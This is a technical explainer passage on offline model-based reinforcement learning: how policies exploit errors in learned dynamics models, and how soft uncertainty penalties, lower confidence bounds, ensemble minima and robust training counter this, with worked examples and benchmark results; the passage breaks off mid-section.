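# Worst-case estimates, halt states and truncated rollouts as alternatives to soft uncertainty penalties

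## How a policy exploits a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. In the model-based form, much of this learning happens inside a simulator, a neural network trained on recorded data to predict what will happen next. Practising there avoids the expense and damage that real-world trials can cause. But the simulator makes errors, and during training a policy (the rule, usually another neural network, by which the program chooses its actions) tends to drift towards situations where those errors raise its score. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it results in a lower return in reality than the model predicts. The defences all make training more pessimistic where the model looks unreliable, whether by slightly lowering a doubtful prediction or by ending the simulated episode immediately.

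### States, rewards and returns

For example, a delivery robot might have to cross a yard. Its state is everything that currently matters, such as its position, speed and load. Its action is a command to the motors. After each action, the robot is in a new state and receives a reward, which is a number the designer assigns to outcomes. The designer might give it a set amount for each metre of progress and a little for every second the cargo stays intact.

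The policy should maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. 1 − γ can also be seen as the chance that the episode ends at the next step, so a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Small errors add up over that horizon. If a model overstates the reward by 0.1 at every step, it overstates the return by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

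The value of a state is the return that a given policy can expect from there on. It can be estimated by running the policy to the end many times and averaging the returns, but this is slow and noisy. The usual shortcut is bootstrapping, which uses the current estimate of a later state's value as part of the training target for an earlier one. The one-step target is r + γV(s′), where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and V the current estimate. If the robot earns 1, the estimate for the next state is 10 and γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the next state is really a ditch worth 0, the target should be 1, and the error passes almost undiminished to the earlier state, then to the one before that. A target can also add up k steps of discounted rewards before using the estimate, which then has weight γᵏ.

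Bootstrapping is unnecessary where an episode terminates, because the value of whatever follows is fixed. In the simplest case, the episode enters an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward, so its value is exactly zero.

### Training from a fixed dataset

Usually a policy acts and training corrects it based on the results. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from a fixed dataset of steps recorded from another policy or a human driver. Each step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The new policy does not act in the real environment until training is over, which is why offline training is used in fields such as medicine and driving, where trial and error can hurt people.

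The model-based approach first trains a network on the dataset to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. It then generates rollouts from starting states that are often taken from the dataset. At each step, the policy chooses an action and the learned model predicts the next state and reward, and this repeats from the predicted state for a set number of steps. The policy learns only from these imagined steps. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes state-of-the-art model-based methods in general as working this way, with a learned dynamics model generating the trajectories, a learned reward model scoring them, and policy updates never querying the true environment.

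The problem starts with coverage, the extent to which the recorded data include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. If nobody ever drove behind the warehouse, the model will still predict what happens there, but no data constrain the prediction. Rollouts make this worse because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that seemingly small one-step errors can accumulate this way and distort estimates of long-run return.

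A robot learning online would try the imagined shortcut, land in the ditch and add the failure to its data, but training on a fixed dataset doesn't allow this correction. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing exploited models with human preferences, says that a policy that plans in the model "will find and exploit exactly those unreliable transitions".

### From random errors to systematic overestimates

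Model errors don't cancel out, even if the model underrates routes as often as it overrates them. The policy chooses routes using the model's estimates, so it favors the overrated ones.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, goes through their simplest case. Three options all have a true value of zero. Their estimates are independent and right on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten, so anyone who always takes the top-rated option will be disappointed by those amounts on average.

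The general proof takes two lines. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

estimate(i) − true(i) ≥ estimate(j) − true(j),

because i has at least as high an estimate as j and at most as high a true value. The right-hand side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

An option can be chosen less often because its value is estimated precisely. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only when the other nine all underestimate the item's value, which happens in about one contest in five hundred. Similarly, a route that the model predicts perfectly will rarely rank above nine equally good routes that it predicts badly.

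Training a policy is a contest of this kind among all the policies the network can express. The main danger is the unevenness of the learned model's noise, rather than the number of policies. The largest errors lie where data are sparse, so a search for the highest estimate tends to end there. If the noise were the same everywhere, the overestimate would grow slowly with the number of options, reaching only about 3.2 standard deviations for a thousand options of equal value. It would be smaller still if the options differed in value or their errors were correlated.

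A policy can exploit a model even when the model is not noisy and is accurate by the usual tests. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a synthetic version of the problem of assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard model-based method still predicted gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem run from 22% to 75%. The paper also constructs examples in which the false gain grows arbitrarily large even though the model is accurate on held-out data, stable and well calibrated, and the policy is trained on one half of the data and evaluated on the other. In one example the cause is regularisation, which pulls a model's estimates towards simpler ones to prevent overfitting. This leaves a bias that is small on the historical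 data but can become large on the cases a new policy favours. Refugee assignment is a single decision, with no rollouts in which errors could compound, so a multi-step problem has if anything more room for the same failure. When a policy is trained offline, low validation error on the recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to optimise against.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mostly negative answer to whether a better model could escape exploitation altogether, using a stricter definition than the one above. It calls a model exploitable if the model reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies. On large sets of policies, such reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every policy correctly, or either the model's ranking or the true one treats all policies as equal. The theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists.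 Training may not find it, and little return may be lost if it does. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

The damage varies a good deal in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link pendulum must swing upright, based on three training runs with ten test episodes each. It tentatively attributes the small gaps to predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

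### What happens with no safeguard

The experiment that shows the problem most plainly is in *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020). It used four simulated robots (the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the four-legged Ant), with a physics simulator standing in for reality. For each robot, the researchers collected the equivalent of a million steps from a partially trained policy, fitted a dynamics model to that data, and optimised a new policy inside the model with no protection against its errors. From time to time they scored the new policy in the physics simulator, but they did not use those scores in training.

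On Hopper and HalfCheetah, real return rose for a few hundred steps of policy improvement, then fell quickly. With the same optimiser, return was stable and rose almost steadily when the researchers added their own safeguard, a halt state that the policy enters when it leaves familiar states.

Kidambi and colleagues read the fall in the unguarded policy's real return as a sign of over-exploitation. Their comparison plots only real return, not the return the unguarded model predicted, so this diagnosis is an inference. It is a good one, since an optimiser that was merely unstable should have misbehaved in the guarded runs too. Before its decline, the unguarded policy did surprisingly well, with results comparable to those of BCQ and BEAR, two earlier offline methods that use no learned model. Stopping at the right time would have produced a respectable policy, but a designer would need the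 real-return curve to know when to stop, and offline training does not supply it.

### Ensemble disagreement as a warning

A safeguard needs a way to tell where the model is unreliable, without access to the truth. The common tool is an ensemble of models trained on the same data from different random starting points, usually with the data in a different order. The data push the members towards the same answer where examples are plentiful, but each member extrapolates in its own way where examples are missing, so their disagreement serves as an uncertainty estimate u(s,a) for action a in state s. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the members' predictions, which *CLEAR* (2025) traces to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

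This disagreement measures lack of data, not inherent randomness. Suppose the robot has crossed an icy patch ten thousand times and slid left on half of them. No member can predict the next slide, but all of them agree on the odds, so u is close to zero. It should be, because the average outcome is well known and more data would not help. Now suppose the robot has never been through a certain gate. Passing through it may be perfectly predictable, but the members will probably disagree about what lies beyond. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the ice aleatoric and the uncertainty about the gate epistemic. Exploitation depends mainly on the epistemic kind. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard setup, in which each member outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance is that member's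 estimate of the randomness, and the spread between the members' means reflects the lack of data.

However, the members of an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble does not explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs. If the members converge to similar solutions, u is low even when their shared prediction is wrong, which creates a blind spot. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) identifies one structural reason. All the members learn from one dataset, so their spread captures the uncertainty that comes from randomness in training but misses the part that a different sample of data would have revealed. In that paper's experiments, the part that the spread captures appeared to be the larger one.

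Lu and colleagues tested how well the warning works when a policy exploits the model. They trained policies without any penalty, selected those whose predicted return most exceeded their real return, and replayed the imagined steps in the physics simulator to measure the model's true error. They then compared several uncertainty measures with that error, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match in ranking. One measure, the largest difference between any two ensemble members' predictions, scored 0.77 on Hopper for recorded data from other policies and 0.75 for the exploitative steps. On HalfCheetah it fell from 0.79 to 0.58. The measure is useful, but on one of the two robots it was noticeably weaker on the exploitative steps, where a designer needs it.

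### Four options and four responses

An invented example lets the reader compare the safeguards by hand. The delivery robot has four options, and an ensemble of three models predicts the return of each. The predicted return is the mean of the three predictions, and u is their sample standard deviation. For option B, the predictions deviate from their mean by −2, 0 and 2, so u is √(8/2) = 2.

| Option | Members' predictions | Predicted return | u | True return |
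|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a known route | 9.9, 10, 10.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| B, a badly overrated route | 18, 20, 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| C, a route in a near blind spot | 14.8, 15, 15.2 | 15 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D, standing still | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A is the right choice. With no safeguard, the policy picks B, which is predicted to yield 20 but yields 0, worse than not moving. The ensemble gives only a faint warning about B, since the true error is ten times u. For C, the error is 75 times u, and u is only 0.1 higher than for the sound route A.

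A safeguard that rules out only B achieves little, because the policy moves on to C, where the uncertainty estimate does not detect the exploitation, and still gets 0. A safeguard strict enough to rule out A as well leaves the robot standing still, which earns 5 instead of a possible 10.

Designers have four main responses. The soft penalty trains the policy on the reward minus a coefficient λ times u(s,a). A lower confidence bound replaces the estimate with its mean minus a multiple β of its estimated standard deviation, while a worst case takes the lowest value over a set of models the designer considers plausible. A halt state is an artificial low-reward state that the imagined episode enters when uncertainty passes a threshold and never leaves. Truncation stops the rollout early but still counts future value, which it normally estimates by bootstrapping.

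## The starting point: subtracting a penalty from the reward

The soft penalty is the mildest of these responses and the one against which the harsher ones define themselves. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, gave it its standard form:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this as the generic formula. Yu and colleagues also proved that, under one strong assumption, a policy's return with the penalized reward r̃ never exceeds its return in the real environment.

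### The procedure

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) adds a penalty to an earlier method called MBPO. It has four steps.

1. Train the ensemble. Yu and colleagues trained seven networks, each predicting a mean and a variance, and kept the five that best predicted 1,000 held-out steps.
2. Roll out the policy from recorded states. At each step, one of the five networks, picked at random, serves as the model. On the standard benchmark a rollout lasted one or five steps.
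3. Subtract λu(s,a) from each imagined reward and store the step.
4. Train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on batches of 256 steps, 5% of them recorded and the rest imagined. Then return to step 2 with the improved policy.

The algorithm in step 4 needs no changes, because the reward already includes the penalty for model uncertainty. Penalties add up over a rollout with the same discounting as rewards.

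### The lower bound and its assumption

The proof compares a policy's imagined return with its real one. Suppose the delivery robot follows the policy inside the model for the first j steps and in the real yard after that. With j = 0 the whole episode is real, and as j grows the whole episode becomes imagined. Raising j by one moves a single step from reality into the model, which changes only where that step lands. The gap between the two returns is therefore a sum of one-step differences along the imagined rollout:

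imagined return − real return = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ G(sₜ,aₜ)].

Here G(s,a) is the average real value of the next state the model predicts, minus the average real value of the actual next state. If the model predicts that the robot will be on a path worth 10 when it would really be in a ditch worth 0, G is 10 for that step, however accurate the later predictions are.

Nobody knows the real values, so Yu and colleagues replace G with something larger. They show that |G| is at most c times a distance between the model's distribution of next states and the true one, where c reflects how much values can vary. They then assume that u(s,a) is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. With λ = γc, it follows that

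real return ≥ imagined return − λ × (expected discounted sum of u along the imagined rollout).

The right-hand side is the penalised return, which the policy is trained to maximise. The inequality holds for every policy at once, including any that exploits the model, so the true return of the policy with the highest penalised return cannot be lower than that penalised return.

A second result limits how much return the learned policy can lose through caution. Its real return is at least the real return of any other policy π minus 2λ times the expected sum of u along π's imagined rollouts. For the policy that collected the data, u should be small, so the learned policy should be at most slightly worse than that policy.

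The constants make the penalty large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no value exceeds 100, so c is 100 and λ is 99. With this c, the distance is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that model and reality assign to any set of next states. A gap of one percentage point then subtracts almost a full step's maximum reward. In a deterministic environment, the distance is 1 everywhere, however good the model, because reality puts all its probability on one next state while the network spreads its own over a continuum. This makes the result useless there. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative distance that measures how far apart the predictions lie, but it requires a limit on how fast value changes between nearby states. They concede that this is generally impossible to verify, and at the edge of a ditch value would change too fast for any but a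 very loose limit.

### What the practical penalty measures

The working algorithm sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state and reward, instead of using either distance. Yu and colleagues write that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they leave λ for the user to choose.

NeurIPS accepted *MOPO* (2020), and the paper's reviews are public. One reviewer objected that a network's predicted variance represents inherent randomness, whereas offline learning depends on whether the data cover the situation. The test environments ran in MuJoCo, a deterministic physics simulator, so the correct variance was generally zero. The reviewer concluded that either something other than the theory explained MOPO's gains or the benchmark was a poor test. Another reviewer said that without the theory, the argument for the method amounted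 to "we tried this regularisation and it worked".

The objection is correct by definition, but a network's predicted variance is learned. A network that fits deterministic data imperfectly has to predict some variance to account for its own misfit, and the misfit is often larger where data are thin. Predicted variance can therefore carry some information about ignorance, though how much differs between experiments. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, plotted both kinds of uncertainty for a four-legged robot as predictions ran further ahead. Disagreement between the members' means rose with the true error, while the predicted variance stayed low. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built safety filters for a simulated car from several uncertainty measures. The filter based on the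 largest predicted variance kept 79% of runs safe, compared with 93% for one based on the spread of the means and 97% for one designed to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

Later work describes the MOPO penalty inconsistently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOPO's u as ensemble disagreement, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) lists papers that interpret the penalty as aleatoric, epistemic or both. Anyone comparing published results has to check which u each experiment used.

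### Does the penalty help?

Yu and colleagues changed only the penalty in MOPO. Two tasks used mixed data, which is the experience a policy accumulated during training. In the other two, the data came from robots trained to run, but the new policy had to make HalfCheetah jump or the Ant run at a 30-degree angle. It therefore had to leave the states familiar from the data. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over six runs.

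| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed | Walker2d, mixed | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, angled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

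On HalfCheetah with mixed data, the penalty made the runs more consistent but left the average unchanged. On the two tasks that required new behaviour, the policy succeeded only with the penalty. Those two tasks are an unusual test, however, because Yu and colleagues generated the rollouts with random actions, having found that these worked better than the policy's own.

The last row uses an error that can be computed only with the simulator. It improved on MOPO's penalty by 9% in one task and not at all in the other, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign that their estimate was already good. But *COMBO* (2021), by several of the same researchers, reports that MOPO's u could not accurately predict the model's true error on the jumping and angled-running tasks.

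These findings are compatible, because the "true error" in the table is a distance between states, while the bound concerns a difference in value. A ten-centimetre error matters a great deal at the edge of the ditch and hardly at all in the open yard. Even a perfect measure of the distance is therefore an imperfect penalty, and its small advantage is weak evidence of the quality of the practical u.

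The wider benchmark results are also mixed. D4RL is a collection of recorded datasets on which a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. On twelve of these datasets, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO 23.5, with MOPO scoring higher on eleven. The exception was a Hopper dataset in which half the data came from an expert. There MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and plain imitation of the recorded actions 111.9. The second theorem was meant to rule out this outcome, at least when u is small on the recorded data. Poor tuning was part of the cause, since Lu and colleagues later scored above 100 on that dataset with a retuned version of the same penalty.

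### How well u follows the error

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) states that prediction error in unfamiliar regions is typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. Lu and colleagues show how far this holds by comparing u with the true error on datasets from other policies and on rollouts of exploitative policies.

The best measure overall was the ensemble standard deviation, which combines the members' predicted variances with the spread of their means. Its rank correlation with the true error on HalfCheetah was 0.82 on the other datasets and 0.61 on the exploitative rollouts. On Hopper it was 0.79 on both. MOPO's measure did only slightly worse, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.58 on HalfCheetah and 0.71 and 0.73 on Hopper. The reviewer's objection to predicted variance therefore matters less in practice in these two environments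 than one would expect from its logic.

A soft penalty needs u to be proportional to the error, not just to rank the errors correctly. The penalty is proportional to u, so a step with twice the error should have twice the u. On the exploitative rollouts, the linear correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and the error was 0.52 on HalfCheetah and 0.55 on Hopper. A straight line fitted to u would account for less than a third of the variation in error. The penalty is far too small for some errors and far too large for some accurate predictions, and adjusting λ can't correct this because it scales every penalty by the same factor.

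The exploitative policies were trained without a penalty, so their training did not specifically favour errors that u misses. Training on r̃ rewards exploiting such errors, so the correlation along the resulting policy's rollouts could be even lower.

A better estimate seems to help. *SUMO* (2024) kept MOPO's penalty but replaced u with an estimate made by searching for similar recorded steps, and the average benchmark score rose from 59.7 to 69.3.

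### Two ways past the penalty

The delivery robot's four options show what adjusting λ can and cannot achieve. For simplicity, we apply the penalty once, to the whole predicted return. The known route A scores 10 − 0.1λ, the badly overrated route B scores 20 − 2λ, route C, which lies in a near blind spot, scores 15 − 0.2λ, and standing still, D, scores 5.

| λ | A | B | C | D | Choice | True return |
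|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 | B | 0 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 18 | 14.8 | 5 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 10 | 14 | 5 | C | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | −20 | 11 | 5 | C | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | −100 | 3 | 5 | D | 5 |

B and C tie where 20 − 2λ = 15 − 0.2λ, which gives λ ≈ 2.8. The policy picks B below that value and C between it and 50. At λ = 50, A, C and D all score 5. Above 50, the policy picks D and the robot stands still. A is never the sole winner, because it beats C only when λ is above 50 and beats D only when λ is below 50.

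This example is deliberately a hard case for the penalty. If standing still were worth 4 instead of 5, A would win for any λ between 50 and 60. But the designer would still have to find that narrow range without seeing the true returns, and every λ from 0 to 50 would look fine inside the model.

B wins at low λ because a large enough imagined reward can outweigh a soft penalty. The policy then takes route B even though the ensemble flags it as uncertain. Raising λ fixes this. Seo and colleagues saw something similar with a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack. A policy trained with λ = 0.5 still failed in 63% of ordinary runs and 95% of harder ones. A filter that overrode the same policy when its actions led towards known failures or past an uncertainty threshold cut failures to 26% and 36%, although many more runs then ended unfinished. They tried only one λ, so a higher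 one might have closed part of the gap.

C wins because its low u keeps its penalty small, however large its true error is. Any λ high enough to stop C from winning also makes the sound route A unattractive. If the three models had agreed exactly on 15, C would have had no penalty and would have won at every λ above 2.5.

In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among moving obstacles it could only partly observe. The planner subtracted ensemble disagreement from the score of each candidate path. Collisions rose from 26% with no penalty to 30% at λ = 1 and 34% at λ = 5. Wang suggests that the penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, which in narrow corridors were often close to obstacles. With 200 episodes per setting, chance could account for part of the rise, but the results show no sign of the intended fall in collisions.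 Wang limits the claim to partly observable settings where costs change abruptly, and says such penalties work better elsewhere.

In this example, λu covers the whole error only if λ is at least 10 for B and at least 75 for C. Setting λ to 75 therefore satisfies the theorem's assumption and makes every penalised score a true lower bound, but it also makes the robot stand still.

### Choosing λ

In theory, λ follows from the discount factor and the range of values. In practice, u has no fixed relation to the error, so λ has to correct for the mismatch. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ when u underestimates the error and a smaller one when u overestimates it. A designer with only recorded data cannot easily tell which case applies.

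For most D4RL datasets they tried λ = 1 and λ = 5, each with rollouts of one and five steps, and reported the combination with the best final performance. Choosing the combination this way requires running the candidates in the real environment. *COMBO* objects that such tuning contradicts the purpose of offline learning.

Searching only two values of λ was also too narrow. When Lu and colleagues searched more widely, the best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39 across twelve datasets, partly because the definition of u and the ensemble size also varied. For instance, if u is a maximum over the ensemble members, it tends to grow as members are added. A value of λ from one paper is therefore of little use in another project unless u is the same. The size of λu relative to the reward is a better guide.

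Lu and colleagues automated the choice of λ by adjusting it during training to keep the penalty near a target size. With a single target for all datasets, longer rollouts and the ensemble standard deviation, their method outscored MOPO, which was tuned separately for each dataset. The adjustment removes the problem of units, but the designer still has to choose the target.

The usable range of λ can be narrow. Li and colleagues trained their four-legged robot on r̃, using several values of λ and the variance of the members' means as u. At 0.5 and below, the policy earned high imagined rewards but collided with things or failed to walk when they tested it outside the model. At 1.0 it walked well. At 2.0 and above it mostly stood in place, as in option D. Choosing λ by imagined reward alone would have favoured the low values that failed, so designers who tune it this way will tend to set it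 too low.

### The case for a soft penalty

Yu and colleagues argued that, despite these weaknesses, a soft penalty has an advantage over a hard limit on uncertainty. They compared MOPO with the halt state of Kidambi and colleagues. A soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, whereas a halt state ends the episode at the first risky action.

Suppose the known road gives the robot a reward of 10, and a road through an unfamiliar gate gives 16. Crossing the gate takes two steps with u = 1 each, and u is zero everywhere else. With λ = 2, the penalty for crossing is 4, so the gate road is still better, 12 to 10. A halt state with a threshold of 0.5 would cut off all reward beyond the gate, so the robot would never take that road.

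Lu and colleagues found that the median error across 30,000 imagined rollouts grew with the number of steps. In individual rollouts, however, the error tended to spike, and then the predictions became accurate again. They suggest penalising the bad steps without stopping the rollout.

They measured the model's error by placing the simulator in each imagined state and comparing one step of prediction with one step of physics. A low error after a spike therefore means that the model again predicts well from the imagined state, but the real robot may be in a different one. If the robot actually fails at the uncertain step, it will never reach the later states, however accurately the model predicts from them. The penalty at that step is then the only deduction for all the later reward the robot loses, which is why the theoretical λ has to be so large. A λ low enough to make short crossings of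 uncertain regions attractive gives up that protection.

Results on tasks that need new behaviour tend to favour soft penalties but are not conclusive. In *COMBO*'s comparison, MOPO beat the method of Kidambi and colleagues at making HalfCheetah jump, by 4,017 to 3,229, and at closing a door with a robot arm, by 66% to 43% of attempts. It lost narrowly on the angled run, by 2,531 to 2,660. The two methods also train their policies differently, so the form of the penalty may not be the cause of these differences.

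On the jumping task, MOPO more than doubled the return of the best recorded episode, which a policy confined to familiar states could hardly have done. But when Yu and colleagues changed the Ant's target direction from 30 degrees to 60, MOPO's average return was 841, less than half that of the best episode in the data, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

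## Replacing the estimate with a lower bound or a worst case

A soft penalty leaves the value estimate alone and lowers the reward, at a rate λ that the designer has to guess. A harsher approach replaces the estimate with a figure that the true value should rarely fall below. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts β standard deviations from each value estimate, with β taken from a confidence argument. The ensemble minimum method trains N value networks and uses their lowest estimate. Robust training searches the models that fit the recorded data for the one in which the policy does worst, and optimises the policy against it.

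These procedures mostly work with action values. Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

### Subtracting a confidence width

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) begins with a single choice among actions whose average rewards come from recorded trials. If each trial has noise of standard deviation 1, an average over n trials has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Suppose one action averaged 1.0 over 100 trials and another scored 1.5 in its only trial. A policy that picks the highest average chooses the second, largely because one trial is too few to average out luck. Subtracting twice each average's standard deviation leaves 0.8 for the first action and −0.5 for the second, so a policy that uses these lower values chooses the first.

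Their algorithm extends this to episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It works backwards from the end.

1. Set the value of whatever follows the last step to zero.
2. For each state and action at step h, estimate from the data the reward plus the average value of the next state.
3. Subtract a width Γ(s,a), then clip the result so that it is neither negative nor larger than the number of steps left.
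4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result. That result becomes the state's value, and the algorithm moves to the step before.

Without the clipping, the update is

Q(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + average of V(s′) − Γ(s,a),

where r̂ is the estimated reward. Online reinforcement learning often adds a similar width as a bonus, to draw the policy towards things it has not tried.

The guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, Γ exceeds the estimation error at every state, action and step simultaneously. When it does, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of Γ along the best policy's path. Sparse data about bad actions then do no harm, because a bad action can't be chosen merely because its value was overestimated. The data only have to cover what the best policy does. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes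 that the learned policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

Jin and colleagues derive β for environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. They set β = c·d·H·√log(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of recorded episodes and c is an unspecified constant. In the simplest case, with one feature for each state-action pair, the width is β/√(n+1), where n is the number of times that pair appears in the data at that step.

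The resulting bound can be too conservative to be useful. With 20 state-action pairs, 10 steps, 1,000 episodes, ξ = 0.05 and c = 1, β is about 800, and even a pair visited in all 1,000 episodes gets a width of 25. No return can exceed 10, so clipping sets every value to zero and the policy has no basis for choosing between actions. The theory gives the form of the bound and how fast it improves with more data, but a practical β still has to be tuned.

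Using the estimated variance of the outcome to set the width of the bound recovers some of the loss. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares such widths with ones proportional to H/√n, which assume that outcomes vary as much as possible. If the horizon H is 10 and the return after some action has a standard deviation of 1, the H/√n width is about ten times too large.

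### Taking the lowest of several value networks

Deep networks have no visit counts to put into such a formula, so designers usually measure the width with an ensemble. An, Moon and colleagues did this in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), using value networks trained on the recorded steps without a learned model. Exploitation arises there too, because the training target includes the value of the action the policy would take next, and the policy drifts towards unrecorded actions that the networks overrate.

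Their method, SAC-N, extends soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that already uses the lower of two value networks' estimates. Leaving out a small bonus for varied actions, one round goes as follows.

1. Draw recorded steps (s, a, r, s′) and let the current policy choose an action a′ in each s′.
2. Compute one target for all N networks: y = r + γ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′,a′).
3. Move every network's estimate of Q(s,a) towards y.
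4. Adjust the policy to raise minⱼ Qⱼ in the recorded states.

The method RAVL applies the same minimum to rollouts from a learned model, and language model developers sometimes use the lowest score from several reward models.

An and colleagues point out that the minimum is a lower confidence bound in another form. If the N estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, their minimum averages m − cσ, where c depends only on N:

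| Networks N | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.04 |

These are the constants of the optimizer's curse with the sign reversed. For other sizes N, An and colleagues use the approximation c ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The approximation is within 3% of the exact value for N ≥ 5.

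Adding networks therefore makes the estimate more cautious, but only slowly. Going from 10 networks to 100 raises c by about 60%, and reaching c = 5 would take around two million. Correlation between the estimates weakens the effect further. If every pair has correlation ρ, the minimum averages m − c√(1−ρ)σ. At ρ = 0.75, the minimum of a hundred networks averages only 1.25σ below m, a smaller gap than ten independent networks would give. SAC-N's estimates are probably somewhat correlated, since all its networks learn from the same data towards the same target.

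The effect on results was nevertheless large. Over eighteen D4RL datasets, ordinary soft actor-critic with two networks averaged 16.2 and SAC-N 84.5. CQL, an earlier method that lowers the value of unrecorded actions whether or not the networks agree about them, averaged 73.7. On Hopper data from a medium-quality policy, the score rose from 0.8 with two networks to 100.3 with SAC-N, which needed 500. This increased c only fivefold, but each target contains the next step's minimum, so the deductions accumulate over the horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a constant σ, they add up to about 56σ for two networks and 300σ for 500.

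Five or fewer networks were enough on the datasets that recorded a policy's whole training history, while the other Hopper datasets needed 200 to 500. The number of networks, N, is thus a tuning parameter much like λ, but raising it takes more computation. On the Hopper task, training with 500 networks took twice as long as ordinary soft actor-critic and used four times as much memory. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists the need for a large ensemble as the method's drawback.

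An and colleagues traced this need to networks whose values change in the same way as actions move away from the data. At a recorded action, training brings all the networks to nearly the same value. A small distance k away, each network's value changes by k times its slope in that direction, so the variance between networks is k² times the variance of their slopes. If the slopes are similar in one direction, the values stay close together as the policy moves that way, and taking the minimum barely lowers the estimate. They proved an upper bound on the variance in the direction where it is smallest, and showed that this bound shrinks to zero as the slopes align. On Hopper, they found that policies did much worse when the alignment was strong.

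Their remedy, EDAC, adds a term to the training loss that penalises any two networks for having similar slopes at recorded actions. It averaged 85.2 on the same eighteen datasets and used fewer than 50 networks on the Hopper tasks. The difference was greater on a task where a robot hand learns to turn a pen from only 25 human demonstrations. SAC-N scored 9.5, imitation 25.8 and EDAC 52.1.

However, the networks now disagree near the data partly because they are trained to, so σ behaves more like a measure of distance from the recorded actions than a measure of the uncertainty the data leave. The added term closes the gap near the data, but it acts only on slopes at recorded actions, and the argument assumes that the networks are roughly linear nearby. It does not rule out a shared mistake further out.

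### Training against the worst plausible model

In robust training the designer specifies a set of models instead of a width. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, give the clearest version, called CPPO. It first finds the model P̂ that makes the recorded data most likely. The plausible set then contains every model P in the designer's class whose predictions stay close to those of P̂ on the data:

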